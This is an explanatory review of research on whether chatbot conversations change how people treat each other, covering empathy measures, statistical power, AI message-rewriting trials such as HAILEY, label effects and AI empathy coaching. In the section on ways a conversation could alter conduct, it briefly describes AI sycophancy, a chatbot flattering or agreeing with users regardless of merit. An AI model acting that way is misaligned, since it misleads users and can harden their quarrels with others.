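# Do conversations with AI change how people treat each other? The evidence on empathy and prosocial behaviour

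## What would count as a change in how people treat each other

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write replies. Most people use them for practical things like searching and drafting. Many also ask them to word a difficult message, judge who was right in a quarrel, or keep them company. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether such conversations change how users then treat other people, including how soon they apologise, how harshly they judge strangers, and how much they see their friends.

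Estimates of how many people this concerns depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults at the start of a month-long randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults a narrower question in December 2025. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems, which is about a fifth of the whole sample. The national share may well be lower, because the sample came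 from an online research panel in which 59% of respondents had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

Some American figures look smaller. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) put use for companionship at 4%. Three months later, a survey from Elon University, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", a definition that included people who used AI only for entertainment. Only 38% of that group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about 10% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

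In this group, 53% turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with others. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll in which 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. But a poll of expectations cannot establish whether anyone behaves differently.

### Feelings, words, opinions, plans and acts

Empathy is the obvious thing to measure, but psychologists do not agree on how to define it, as the psychologist Mark Davis notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Davis and colleagues separate perspective taking (building a picture of what someone else thinks or feels), vicarious affect (feeling something similar oneself) and compassion (concern for the other person and a wish to relieve their suffering). They warn against the "jingle fallacy", treating different things as one because they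 share a name, and the "jangle fallacy", treating one thing as several because it has several names. As an example of the second, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, divide empathy into cognitive, affective and motivational kinds, which match Davis's list almost one for one under different names.

For judging the effect of a conversation, the more important distinction is between what people feel, express, think, intend and do. Felt empathy means sharing or caring about another person's feelings, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Expressed empathy is what a person says or writes that shows understanding and care, and researchers score it from the words. Attitudes are what someone thinks of the other person or group, and stated intentions are what they say they will do. Prosocial behaviour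 is an observed act that benefits someone else, such as helping, giving, apologising or repairing a quarrel.

A woman whose brother has lost his job and snapped at her on the phone might paste her reply into a chatbot and send the warmer version it suggests. Her message would score higher for expressed empathy, but she might still be as annoyed with him as before, think him selfish, and never make the visit she promised. A study that counted visits would then find no improvement. She might instead lie awake worrying about him, then write that he just needs to move on. Kumar and colleagues call this "silent empathy". Participants in their experiment reported feeling empathy but often failed to put it into words, and those who described themselves as empathic were no better at expressing it than others.

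So a gain on one of these measures is weak evidence of a gain on the others. Acts are the hardest to observe, but they are the closest to what the public worries about. Expressed empathy also matters in itself, because the brother receives his sister's message but has no access to her feelings.

### Five ways a conversation could alter conduct

The most straightforward way AI could change how people treat each other is by teaching them a skill. Someone can rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot that plays the other person, get comments on the attempt, and try again more times than most friends would tolerate. If AI changes people this way, the empathy they express should rise first, and it should stay higher when they no longer have the AI. An AI that only rewrites a user's messages may not teach the user anything.

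People may also imitate the kindness they meet. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) draw on social cognitive theory, which holds that people learn behaviour by watching others, and argue that people can learn from a chatbot in this way because they respond to it as a social being. They cite a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for 58 weeks on average, in which researchers reported that the aggressive tone children used for commands carried over into their talk with friends and family. The children were repeating their own habit rather than copying the assistant, and the study as they describe it had no comparison group of families without one. In two randomised experiments, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that an AI's language spread into the way people spoke to each other, beyond what a shared task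 vocabulary would produce, but this does not show that people would also pick up an AI's patience.

A third possibility is that the conversation corrects a false belief. A man who thinks that supporters of another party despise him, or that a neighbour belongs to some plot, has a reason to be cold towards them. Good evidence might remove that reason, but he might stay cold anyway, since people often dislike each other for several reasons. AI is better placed to correct beliefs about voters or vaccines, where it can draw on public evidence, than beliefs about the neighbour, where it has only the user's word.

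That same limitation can lead to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user regardless of merit. The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, expects AI support mostly to reinforce what people already think, because it is not critical enough and is based only on what they choose to share. In a quarrel, this would make the user surer of being right and less willing to apologise. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. But because approval is pleasant, users' satisfaction with the advice is a poor guide to how it affects the other person.

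Finally, people may spend less time with each other. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) traces this argument to a 2010 paper by Bryson, which held that time spent on artificial relationships detracts from human ones, and to research on harm from social media and gaming. The psychologist Desmond Ong also worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who take every upset to an AI get less practice at coping and lose the push that loneliness gives them to seek company. Neither effect is certain. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of television, and a shy person might come away more willing to ring a friend. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is one of the studies that have tested the question using random assignment.

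One conversation can set off several of these processes at once, and they may have opposing effects. For example, a chatbot might help someone phrase a complaint more gently but also assure them that the complaint is entirely fair, which could prolong the quarrel even though the message is better.

### Persistence, carry-over and displacement

Most experiments measure people minutes after the conversation ends. Persistence is the share of that immediate effect still present at a later follow-up:

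persistence = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

The effect at each measurement is the difference between the people who had the conversation and a comparison group. Suppose both groups start at 50 on a 100-point scale of warmth towards a relative. Straight after the conversation, the AI group scores 60 and the comparison group 52, an effect of 8 points. Two months later they score 57 and 53, so the effect is 4 points and persistence is 50%. A researcher who had followed only the AI group would have seen a gain of 10 points fall to 7 and reported 70% persistence. The comparison group's score changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a family holiday, a change in the news or answering the same questions twice, and those reasons also affect the AI group.

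The fraction of the effect that lasts is unreliable when the immediate effect, which it is divided by, is small and uncertain. It will also be too high if people who disliked the conversation are more likely to skip the follow-up questionnaire.

Carry-over is a change that starts in a conversation with AI and later shows up in how the person treats other people. Guingrich and Graziano describe it as a two-step effect. The first step, which is the only one most research covers, is how someone responds to the AI. The second is how they act when they next deal with a person.

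*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how to test the second step. Participants had two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a picture with a partner. GPT-4 wrote the partner's replies in every case, but half the participants knew their partner was an AI, while the other half believed it was a person named Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. Those who knew they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower. A second experiment produced the same result, even when participants were told that Taylor would never see the ratings. A separate panel of 946 people found the two groups' own captions equally funny, so the harsher ratings can't be explained by participants having written funnier captions with a partner they knew was an AI.

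This is a clear but modest example of carry-over. Participants judged Taylor, a stranger, on one weak pun. They gave the rating immediately, and Tey and colleagues leave open how long the harshness lasts.

Displacement means that time or closeness with AI replaces time or closeness with people. To show it, researchers have to measure people's relationships with each other, such as hours spent with friends or how close they feel to their family, and find that these are lower than they would otherwise have been. Heavy use of a chatbot or fondness for one is not enough. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users would rather talk with friends and family and 11% with AI. This is mildly reassuring about what people want, but it is only weak evidence of how they spend their time.

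### Reading the experiments

It is hard to tell how people would have treated each other without AI conversations, because people choose whether to confide in a chatbot. In Rainie and Husser's (2026) tables for *The Rise of AI Companions*, 29% of the least sociable users had turned to AI when lonely, against 15% of the most sociable. If a survey finds that heavy users are isolated, their isolation could therefore have led to the heavy use, rather than resulted from it. A randomised trial assigns conversations by chance, so the groups start out alike on average in sociability, temper and everything else, and researchers can attribute a later difference to the conversation.

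Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, main measures and planned analysis. Otherwise, they could measure many things and report only whichever came out well. With six independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is about 26%. Tey and colleagues preregistered their studies but describe their analysis of the conversations as exploratory. In that analysis, people were more demanding towards a partner they knew to be an AI. The evidence for the harsher ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they arose because a demanding manner spilled over.

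What a study can show depends on its comparison group. Comparison with a group that does nothing shows whether the whole experience had an effect, including its novelty and the attention participants received. Comparison with a group that talks to the same AI about something neutral isolates the effect of the topic, and comparison with a group that reads the same facts on a page isolates the effect of dialogue. Tey and colleagues compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who believed they were talking to a human, which isolates the effect of that belief. Their result could mean that talking to AI makes people harsher, or that a few minutes of apparent human company makes them kinder. Researchers could distinguish the two only by adding a group with no partner.

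Because studies use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores within a group, and write the result as *d*. The ratings were harsher by 0.21 to 0.24 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen person from the AI group would rate lower than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Effects this small can't be seen in any one person, but they could still matter across millions of users if they last.

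Many of the scores now come from language models, because reading tens of thousands of messages by hand would take too long. Kumar and colleagues had a model rate participants' replies on three things that help people feel heard (inviting them to say more, validating their emotions, showing understanding) and three that do the reverse (giving unrequested advice, turning the talk to oneself, dismissing emotions). The overall score is the first three ratings minus the last three. Before any training, scores ranged from −11 to 12 with a standard deviation of 4.1, so half a standard deviation is about two points.

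The scoring model may reward a style. People coached on a list of good listening habits will do well when a model scores them on much the same list, whether or not a person in distress would feel any better. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked independent human raters which of two conversations was more empathic, and the raters' choices agreed with the scores. Tey and colleagues used GPT-4 to code how people spoke to their partners and found the same pattern with human coders. These checks support the scores as measures of expressed empathy, but not as measures of what the writer felt or did next.

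A study with two equal groups needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level. With *n* people per group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The true effect has to be 2.8 times that, which is 1.96 to reach the 5% threshold plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*².

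| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.3 | about 175 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |

The sample a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect one third the size takes nine times as many people. A trial with 175 people per group will probably detect an immediate effect of 0.3 SD, but if half of that effect remains at follow-up, detecting it takes about 700 per group, and more must be recruited to allow for dropout. Many follow-ups are too small to test whether an effect lasts. The second experiment by Tey and colleagues kept 526 people after a comprehension check, or about 263 per group, while detecting a true effect of 0.21 SD takes about 356 per group. Finding the result in both experiments supports it more than either sample does alone. Sample size also matters when interpreting a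 finding of "no significant difference". With 50 people per group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 SD or more, so it could easily miss an effect more than twice the size of the harshness effect that Tey and colleagues found.

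## Rewriting a message before it is sent

In AI-assisted rewriting, an AI suggests changes to a message before one person sends it to another. This can directly change how much empathy the message expresses. Any benefit should be easy to detect, because researchers can compare messages written with and without help. It is harder to learn how recipients react to the new wording and whether the writer could produce it alone next time.

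### From draft to suggestion

After the writer types a draft, the system reads it together with the message it answers and suggests new wording for particular phrases or a sentence to insert at a particular place. The writer can accept the suggestions, reword them, ask for others or ignore them before sending the message. The effect on the recipient therefore depends on which suggestions the writer accepts, as *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (2026) points out in the context of negotiation.

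*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes HAILEY, an early system of this kind built for users of TalkLife, an online platform where people give each other emotional support. In the paper's example, someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day, and a peer supporter drafts "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", which acknowledges the stress, and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end.

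The first change is a clear improvement, since "Don't worry" dismisses the feeling. The second is doubtful because it is unrequested advice, which would lower the reply's score under the method Kumar and colleagues later used. The supporter can reload for an alternative, such as a sentence about knowing how difficult work can be, but that sentence claims an experience the supporter may never have had. One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing."

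HAILEY runs on a model adapted from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Sharma and colleagues trained the model by trial and error, rewarding edits that raised a reply's score on a separate empathy classifier while keeping the text fluent and relevant. The classifier scores replies on whether they express an emotional reaction, express understanding and try to explore the other person's feelings.

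### The HAILEY trial

Between April and September 2021, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife users and randomly assigned 139 to a group that could ask HAILEY for suggestions and 161 to a group that wrote without it. Both groups first read a short lesson on empathy, so the trial measures what suggestions add to brief instruction. Each participant then answered ten real posts from the platform's archive, none of them about suicide or self-harm. The replies were not sent to the people who had written the posts, which was a sensible precaution but meant that those people did not judge the support.

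On the classifier's scale of 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, a gain of 19.6%. The percentage overstates the gain, which is only 0.29 points, and both averages are in the bottom third of the scale. The measure also favours HAILEY, because the researchers had trained the system to raise it. Better evidence comes from fifty other TalkLife users who compared pairs of replies to the same post. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time, with the rest tied.

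In a small side experiment, 30 more participants received no suggested wording but could see the classifier's ratings of their drafts. Their replies scored 2.24 on average, well above those written with HAILEY, but human raters preferred them less often (38% against 48%), probably because the participants had learned to write for the score.

HAILEY helped most among the 91 participants who said they found the replies challenging to write. Their average empathy score was 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, a gain of 39%. Among the others, it was 1.60 and 1.79, a gain of 12%. However, participants reported difficulty after writing, so having had help could have changed their answers. Previous experience is a safer way to divide them, because the researchers asked about it at the start. The gain was 34% among the 95 people with no experience of online peer support and 13% among the rest.

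Of the 116 HAILEY users whom Sharma and colleagues sorted by how they worked with it, only 2.6% asked for and used suggestions on every post, while 22% never asked for any. Those who never asked wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13, which the researchers took as a sign that HAILEY could have helped them. But the group without access to HAILEY averaged 1.48, so those who never asked were probably less engaged or less skilled from the outset. Comparing keen and reluctant users is therefore a poor way to measure HAILEY's effect.

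Participants' light reliance on HAILEY during a study that took 21 minutes on average also doesn't show that they learned from it. HAILEY was available throughout the writing, and participants then completed a questionnaire but wrote no replies without help, so the trial cannot show whether anyone became better at supporting people. In *AI can help people be more empathetic about mental health* (2023), UW News asked the senior author, Tim Althoff, whether participants had become reliant or had learned. He cited how they used the suggestions and the 69% who felt more confident afterwards. That confidence is weak evidence of learning, since participants in the later experiment by Kumar and colleagues consistently overrated their own empathic communication.

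Over the last five posts, empathy scores fell by 26% among people writing alone and by 5% among those using HAILEY, which suggests that the system was compensating for tiredness. That would be good for the people receiving the later replies, but it isn't evidence that the supporters learned a skill they could use without HAILEY.

### Political opponents in live chat

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested rewriting on messages that reached another person (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). They recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. On every other turn, the system held back that person's message, whatever its tone, and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point to show understanding,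 another affirmed the partner's right to a different view, and the third was more polite. All were meant to preserve the writer's position. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

The partners benefited most. When the other person had received at least one suggestion, partners rated how understood and respected they felt 4 percentage points higher than in chats without AI. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect and listen to political opponents in general. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, and the estimate rests on the assumption that the suggestions did not affect who stayed.

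The people who used the assistant did not find the conversation any better, but their reciprocity rose almost as much as their partners'. Sending gentler words may have softened their attitude, or they may have been responding to a friendlier partner; the experiment cannot separate the two. The AI had no detectable effect on either side's views about gun regulation. Argyle and colleagues welcomed this, because they had wanted to improve the conversation without persuading anyone. (AI can also draft a statement on behalf of a whole group that disagrees, which a later section covers.)

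Nearly three months later, the researchers followed up with participants and found no evidence that the effects had lasted. They could have missed a small lasting effect, but nothing in the experiment suggests that one assisted chat changes how someone handles later arguments.

### When the recipient suspects help

The partners in that experiment saw only the finished messages. In ordinary life, recipients wonder who wrote a message. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) examined both real and suspected AI use. The researchers had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question in a messaging app and randomly gave some of them "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a sender can tap instead of typing. These made up about 14% of the messages.

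People judged their partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partners used more smart replies. The researchers based this estimate only on differences in use that came from randomly assigned access, so the result can't be explained simply by friendlier people choosing more suggestions. A partner's use of smart replies also led people to write a little more positively themselves, even in messages they composed unaided.

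By contrast, the more people believed that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner, whether or not the partner was using them. Their guesses correlated only weakly with real use (0.22), so they presumably thought worse of some partners who had never used smart replies. This evidence is correlational, though, and a partner who writes stiff, generic messages may irritate people first and arouse suspicion as a result.

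In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, the effect on tone depended on which replies the system suggested. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did. Conversations with Google's standard suggestions were, on average, no more positive than those without suggestions. Smart replies are also far cruder than a chatbot's rewrite of a whole message, which can change what the sender appears to think and feel.

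### The label effect and the choice paradox

Researchers can test suspicion more directly by showing readers the same text and varying whether it is labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label effect is the change in how readers receive a message when they are told that an AI wrote it. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments in which more than 6,000 participants rated identical replies as more supportive when they believed that a person had written them. An earlier experiment, summarised by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, is more relevant to rewriting. The more readers suspected that a person had used AI to edit a reply labelled as human, the less empathic they found it.

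The label can also change what recipients do. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students exchange answers to a series of questions with a supposed partner, whose answers a person or a language model had written in advance. When everyone believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the AI (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-step scale), apparently because its answers disclosed more. In a second comparison, closeness averaged 3.72 among participants who were told their partner was an AI and 4.17 among those who believed it was human, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those told it was an AI also wrote less, about 182 words against 198. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI does better "only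 when labelled as human", but the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not statistically significant.

Labelling advice as AI-written does not always change people's ratings much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, advice from GPT-4 scored 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, and the overall effect of labelling did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Even when labelled as AI, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice labelled as human, which scored 3.64. But the researchers had chosen texts that earlier judges thought sounded human, and participants were judging advice meant for someone else. A person going through a break-up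 may care more about who wrote the advice.

Wenger and colleagues studied whether people choose empathy from a human or an AI when they know the source in advance. Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the first three of the four studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The researchers call this the AI empathy choice paradox, but both findings are weaker than the name suggests. The preference for humans is modest, since indifference would produce 50%, and the ratings are limited because participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen the AI deck. The AI's lead also shrank from 0.89 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2 when the human replies came from writers selected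 for their skill, some of them trained crisis responders.

Perceived effort may explain part of the paradox. Readers found a reply more empathic when they thought more effort had gone into it, and this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones. The theory, as Joshua Wenger describes it in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), is that making an emotional effort for someone signals to them that they matter. The human replies in these studies came from strangers, and Wenger's co-author Daryl Cameron thinks people may accept less skilful empathy from someone they know well.

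If recipients value effort, they should value a message less the more of the work they think AI did. A survey of 1,100 US professionals, reported by HR Dive, fits this. More than 80% considered supervisors sincere when they used a little AI help with a message, but only 40% to 52% did when the help was extensive. Yet people can also see using AI as a form of effort. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took someone's use of AI to communicate with them as a sign of commitment, and one was close to tears when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to get closer to her. All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them more forgiving. The mother had also used AI to understand her daughter, which is easier to admire than having it write the messages.

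### Better messages or better writers

Rewriting can also affect the sender. *Do We Feel Less when AI Feels for Us?* (Kuhr and Stavrova, 2026) asked 267 adults to respond to four imagined friends in distress by copying an AI message, choosing among several, editing one, and writing their own. People felt the least compassion and closeness towards the friend after copying a message and only slightly more after choosing one. Their feelings after editing did not differ significantly from their feelings after writing unaided. Those who changed the AI's draft more also felt more, though this may be because people who care more edit more. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and Merzdorf, 2026), a study of gratitude writing with 401 participants, similarly found that people who accepted more of the AI's inline text felt less in control of what they had written. Participants still rated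 inline text as more usable than an AI that only asked reflective questions, so the most convenient design may not keep people the most involved.

Finding out whether rewriting leaves a lasting skill requires testing people later without the AI. The best evidence comes from other kinds of writing. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with AI later wrote better letters unaided than those who practised without it, although lay forecasters had expected AI to impair learning. Seeing an example that AI had revised worked as well as practising with the tool, which suggests that people learned from seeing a good finished letter.

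Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but produced no detectable gain in knowledge or in the ability to apply it in other contexts. It also covers a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

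In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these than those who had worked alone, and were less willing to keep trying. Solving fractions is very different from consoling a friend, but an AI that writes the whole reply also makes it easy to skip the work.

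None of these experiments tested whether people who had used AI to rewrite supportive messages later wrote better ones alone. By the formula in the previous section, a study would need about 215 people per group to detect a gain the size of Contractor and Reyes'. For now, the case for rewriting with AI is that the recipient may benefit. A brother who has lost his job may be glad of a kinder text even if his sister learned nothing by sending it. If she wants to learn, the evidence favours either writing her own draft, studying the AI's version and then rewriting the message herself, or practising beforehand with feedback, which the next section covers.

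## Coaching people to respond to someone in distress

When AI acts as a coach, the person writes every word and the AI comments afterwards, so any improvement in the next conversation is the person's own. The largest test of this approach is Lend an Ear, the experiment by Kumar and colleagues whose scoring method and "silent empathy" finding came up earlier.

### The Lend an Ear experiment

The researchers recruited 968 US adults, matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which played someone in trouble. The five characters included Emily, a 52-year-old who had just lost her job, and Dan, whose father had died the week before. The first conversation, before any training, served as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Between conversations, one group received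 no feedback, a second watched two videos totalling 92 seconds, a third received feedback from an AI coach, and a fourth had both the videos and the coach.

The coach, also GPT-4o, read the finished conversation and wrote about 120 words of feedback. Its prompt included four worked examples and an instruction to suggest specific things to say, because people can't act on advice like "show empathy". A third of the sentences in its feedback were about validating emotions, and a quarter discouraged giving advice. Participants could also ask the coach questions, and most of their questions were about how to do better.

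One participant's conversations show the kind of change the coaching was meant to produce. In the first, Rachel's mother has cancer, and the participant replies with their own mother's diagnosis and then tells Rachel to take leave from work. In the third, after two rounds of coaching, the participant asks Dan what he most wanted his father to know, and then about his fondest memory. The participant still shows some of the old habits, though, and also tells Dan that his father wouldn't want him to feel sad.

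The table gives an example of each of the six scored behaviours, taken or adapted from the study's materials. It also shows the change in each group, in standard deviations, compared with people who had no feedback. The first three behaviours raise the overall score and the last three lower it.

| Behaviour | Example | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | "What has been the hardest part for you so far?" | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
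| Validating emotions | "It's okay to feel lost right now." | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Demonstrating understanding | "You put in all that effort and still feel overlooked." | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unrequested advice | "Take a leave of absence first." | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | "My mom was diagnosed with cancer last year." | no clear change | −0.22 | no clear change |
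| Dismissing emotions | "He wouldn't want you to feel sad." | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

The videos reduced advice-giving as much as the coach did. In them, a human expert spent a minute and a half telling people to let a friend talk about their feelings rather than try to cheer them up, and that seems to be enough to curb the habit of giving advice. The coach did better at getting people to ask questions, acknowledge feelings and paraphrase, which are harder to learn from a general rule because the right words depend on what the other person has just said.

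The videos raised the overall score by 0.55 SD, the coach by 0.98 SD and the two together by 1.26 SD. These figures are based on an SD of 2.9 points, smaller than the 4.1-point SD of scores before training. Measured against the larger SD, the coach's gain is about 0.7 SD, which is still large for two short rounds of feedback. Kumar and colleagues found no sign that the coach's effect depended on age or sex.

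They also counted how many individuals improved by more than measurement error could explain. Without feedback, 2.9% did, compared with 9.0% after the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. In each of the two coached groups, 0.4% got reliably worse. Coaching may also have helped some of the other three-quarters, because a score from one short conversation is noisy and a person has to change a great deal before anyone can rule out luck. Still, an individual user could not count on a noticeable change.

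### Checking the score with human readers

The coach had in effect told participants how their responses would be scored, and in the HAILEY study people who could see their scores seem to have written to raise them.

In Lend an Ear, human readers agreed with the score when the difference between two conversations was large enough. Kumar and colleagues took 150 conversations from across the range of scores and had 150 people each compare ten pairs, choosing the conversation in each pair that would make the person in trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, readers picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. They picked it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten.

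For the coach's average gain of just under three points, the researchers estimate that a reader would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time. The curve they fitted to the readers' choices gives a slightly lower figure, about 62% on average across the five troubles. Human readers do notice the improvement, but it is much less striking to them than 0.98 SD suggests. The readers were also outsiders judging a transcript, rather than people who had just lost a job or a parent and were receiving the messages themselves.

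### The gap between feeling and expressing

Before the first conversation, participants rated how readily they catch other people's emotions, for example whether they feel pain in their own leg when a film character hurts theirs. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they were "an empathetic person". These ratings explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically they wrote.

Their judgement of their own messages was no better. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scorer agreed for 9%. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. A more generous scorer would narrow these gaps, but strictness less easily explains why people who thought they had shown a lot of understanding scored no higher than people who thought they had shown little.

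Kumar and colleagues conclude that feeling empathy and expressing it are separate abilities. Their data support this for vicarious emotion, but the longer questionnaire measures little of compassion, which might do more to shape what someone writes. Participants also rated how much they had empathised with each partner, and these ratings did not predict their scores either. However, the partner was an AI playing a part, and someone may feel and behave differently when the grieving person is a friend.

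Despite these doubts, the practical lesson holds that people need feedback from someone else, because those in the role-play could not tell from how they felt whether their words were any good. But if people can get better at expressing empathy without feeling more of it, better messages are not evidence that the writer cares more. The researchers say they did not try to teach people to feel what others feel. The experiment shows that practice with an AI can improve how people express empathy, but it leaves open whether their felt empathy changes.

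### Learning to sound like a chatbot

People who learn from the same coach may all write the same consoling message, but participants rarely copied the coach's phrases. They reused a complete phrase suggested by the coach in 1.3% of conversations in the coach-only group, and in one conversation in the group that also had the videos. Three-word fragments, such as "it sounds like", appeared in about a quarter of conversations.

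The researchers then measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by another participant, with 0 meaning identical. A random sample of participants' conversations averaged about 0.44. Four AI models playing the supporter averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, so their messages were much more alike than people's. By the third conversation, messages had become slightly more alike among people who had seen the videos, with or without the coach. The shift in the coach-only group was smaller and could have been due to chance.

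These tests concern wording. In *What AI May Teach Us About Expressing Empathy*, the blogger pilyoung thought the coached replies still resembled a chatbot's, because validation and questions had replaced ordinary encouragement ("you are doing the best you can"). Kumar and colleagues' counts partly support this. Validation rose from 9.0% of what people wrote before training to 13.5% after coaching, which was still much closer to where they started than to the AI models' 24% to 31%.

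Whether this matters depends on the recipient, who may value a friend's message less if they think an AI wrote it, as the label effect suggests. A friend who suddenly writes "it sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" may arouse that suspicion even if she wrote the message herself.

### How far the result reaches

The use of an AI partner does not undermine the finding that people learned something they could apply to new situations, because each conversation involved a different character with a different problem. But every character's background story specified that they needed acknowledgement and that friends' reassurances had missed the point, and none of them wanted practical help. The experiment therefore can't show when advice is the kinder response. A brother who has lost his job, for example, may well want his sister to look over his CV.

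The AI scorer is a smaller problem, because human readers preferred the same conversations. It mainly makes the size of the gain less certain, because the gain is likely to look largest on the scale the coach was teaching.

All the training and testing took about 20 minutes, so the trial couldn't show whether the gains lasted. Not following up was a missed opportunity, because the groups were large enough to detect an effect if half of the coach's gain had lasted. An effect of that size, about 0.35 baseline standard deviations, would have required about 130 people per group, and each coached group had more than 230.

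The most serious gap is that nobody observed participants with a real friend or colleague, so it is untested whether the coaching carries over to real conversations or affects prosocial behaviour of any kind. Kumar and colleagues limit their claims to strangers, acquaintances and colleagues, and accept that comfort between spouses or close friends may draw on shared history that a general coach has no access to.

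### Practice without feedback

People in Lend an Ear who had three conversations without feedback barely changed. Practice alone may even do harm, according to *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 94 novice counsellors practised for 20 minutes with a simulated patient, and half of them could see AI feedback on each reply. Before and after the practice, all of them counselled other simulated patients without help.

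Among people who only practised, the share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Among those who also received feedback, it rose by 5.4 points. That rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was large (0.72 SD). A harder patient at the end than at the start may have contributed to the fall, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both met the same final patient.

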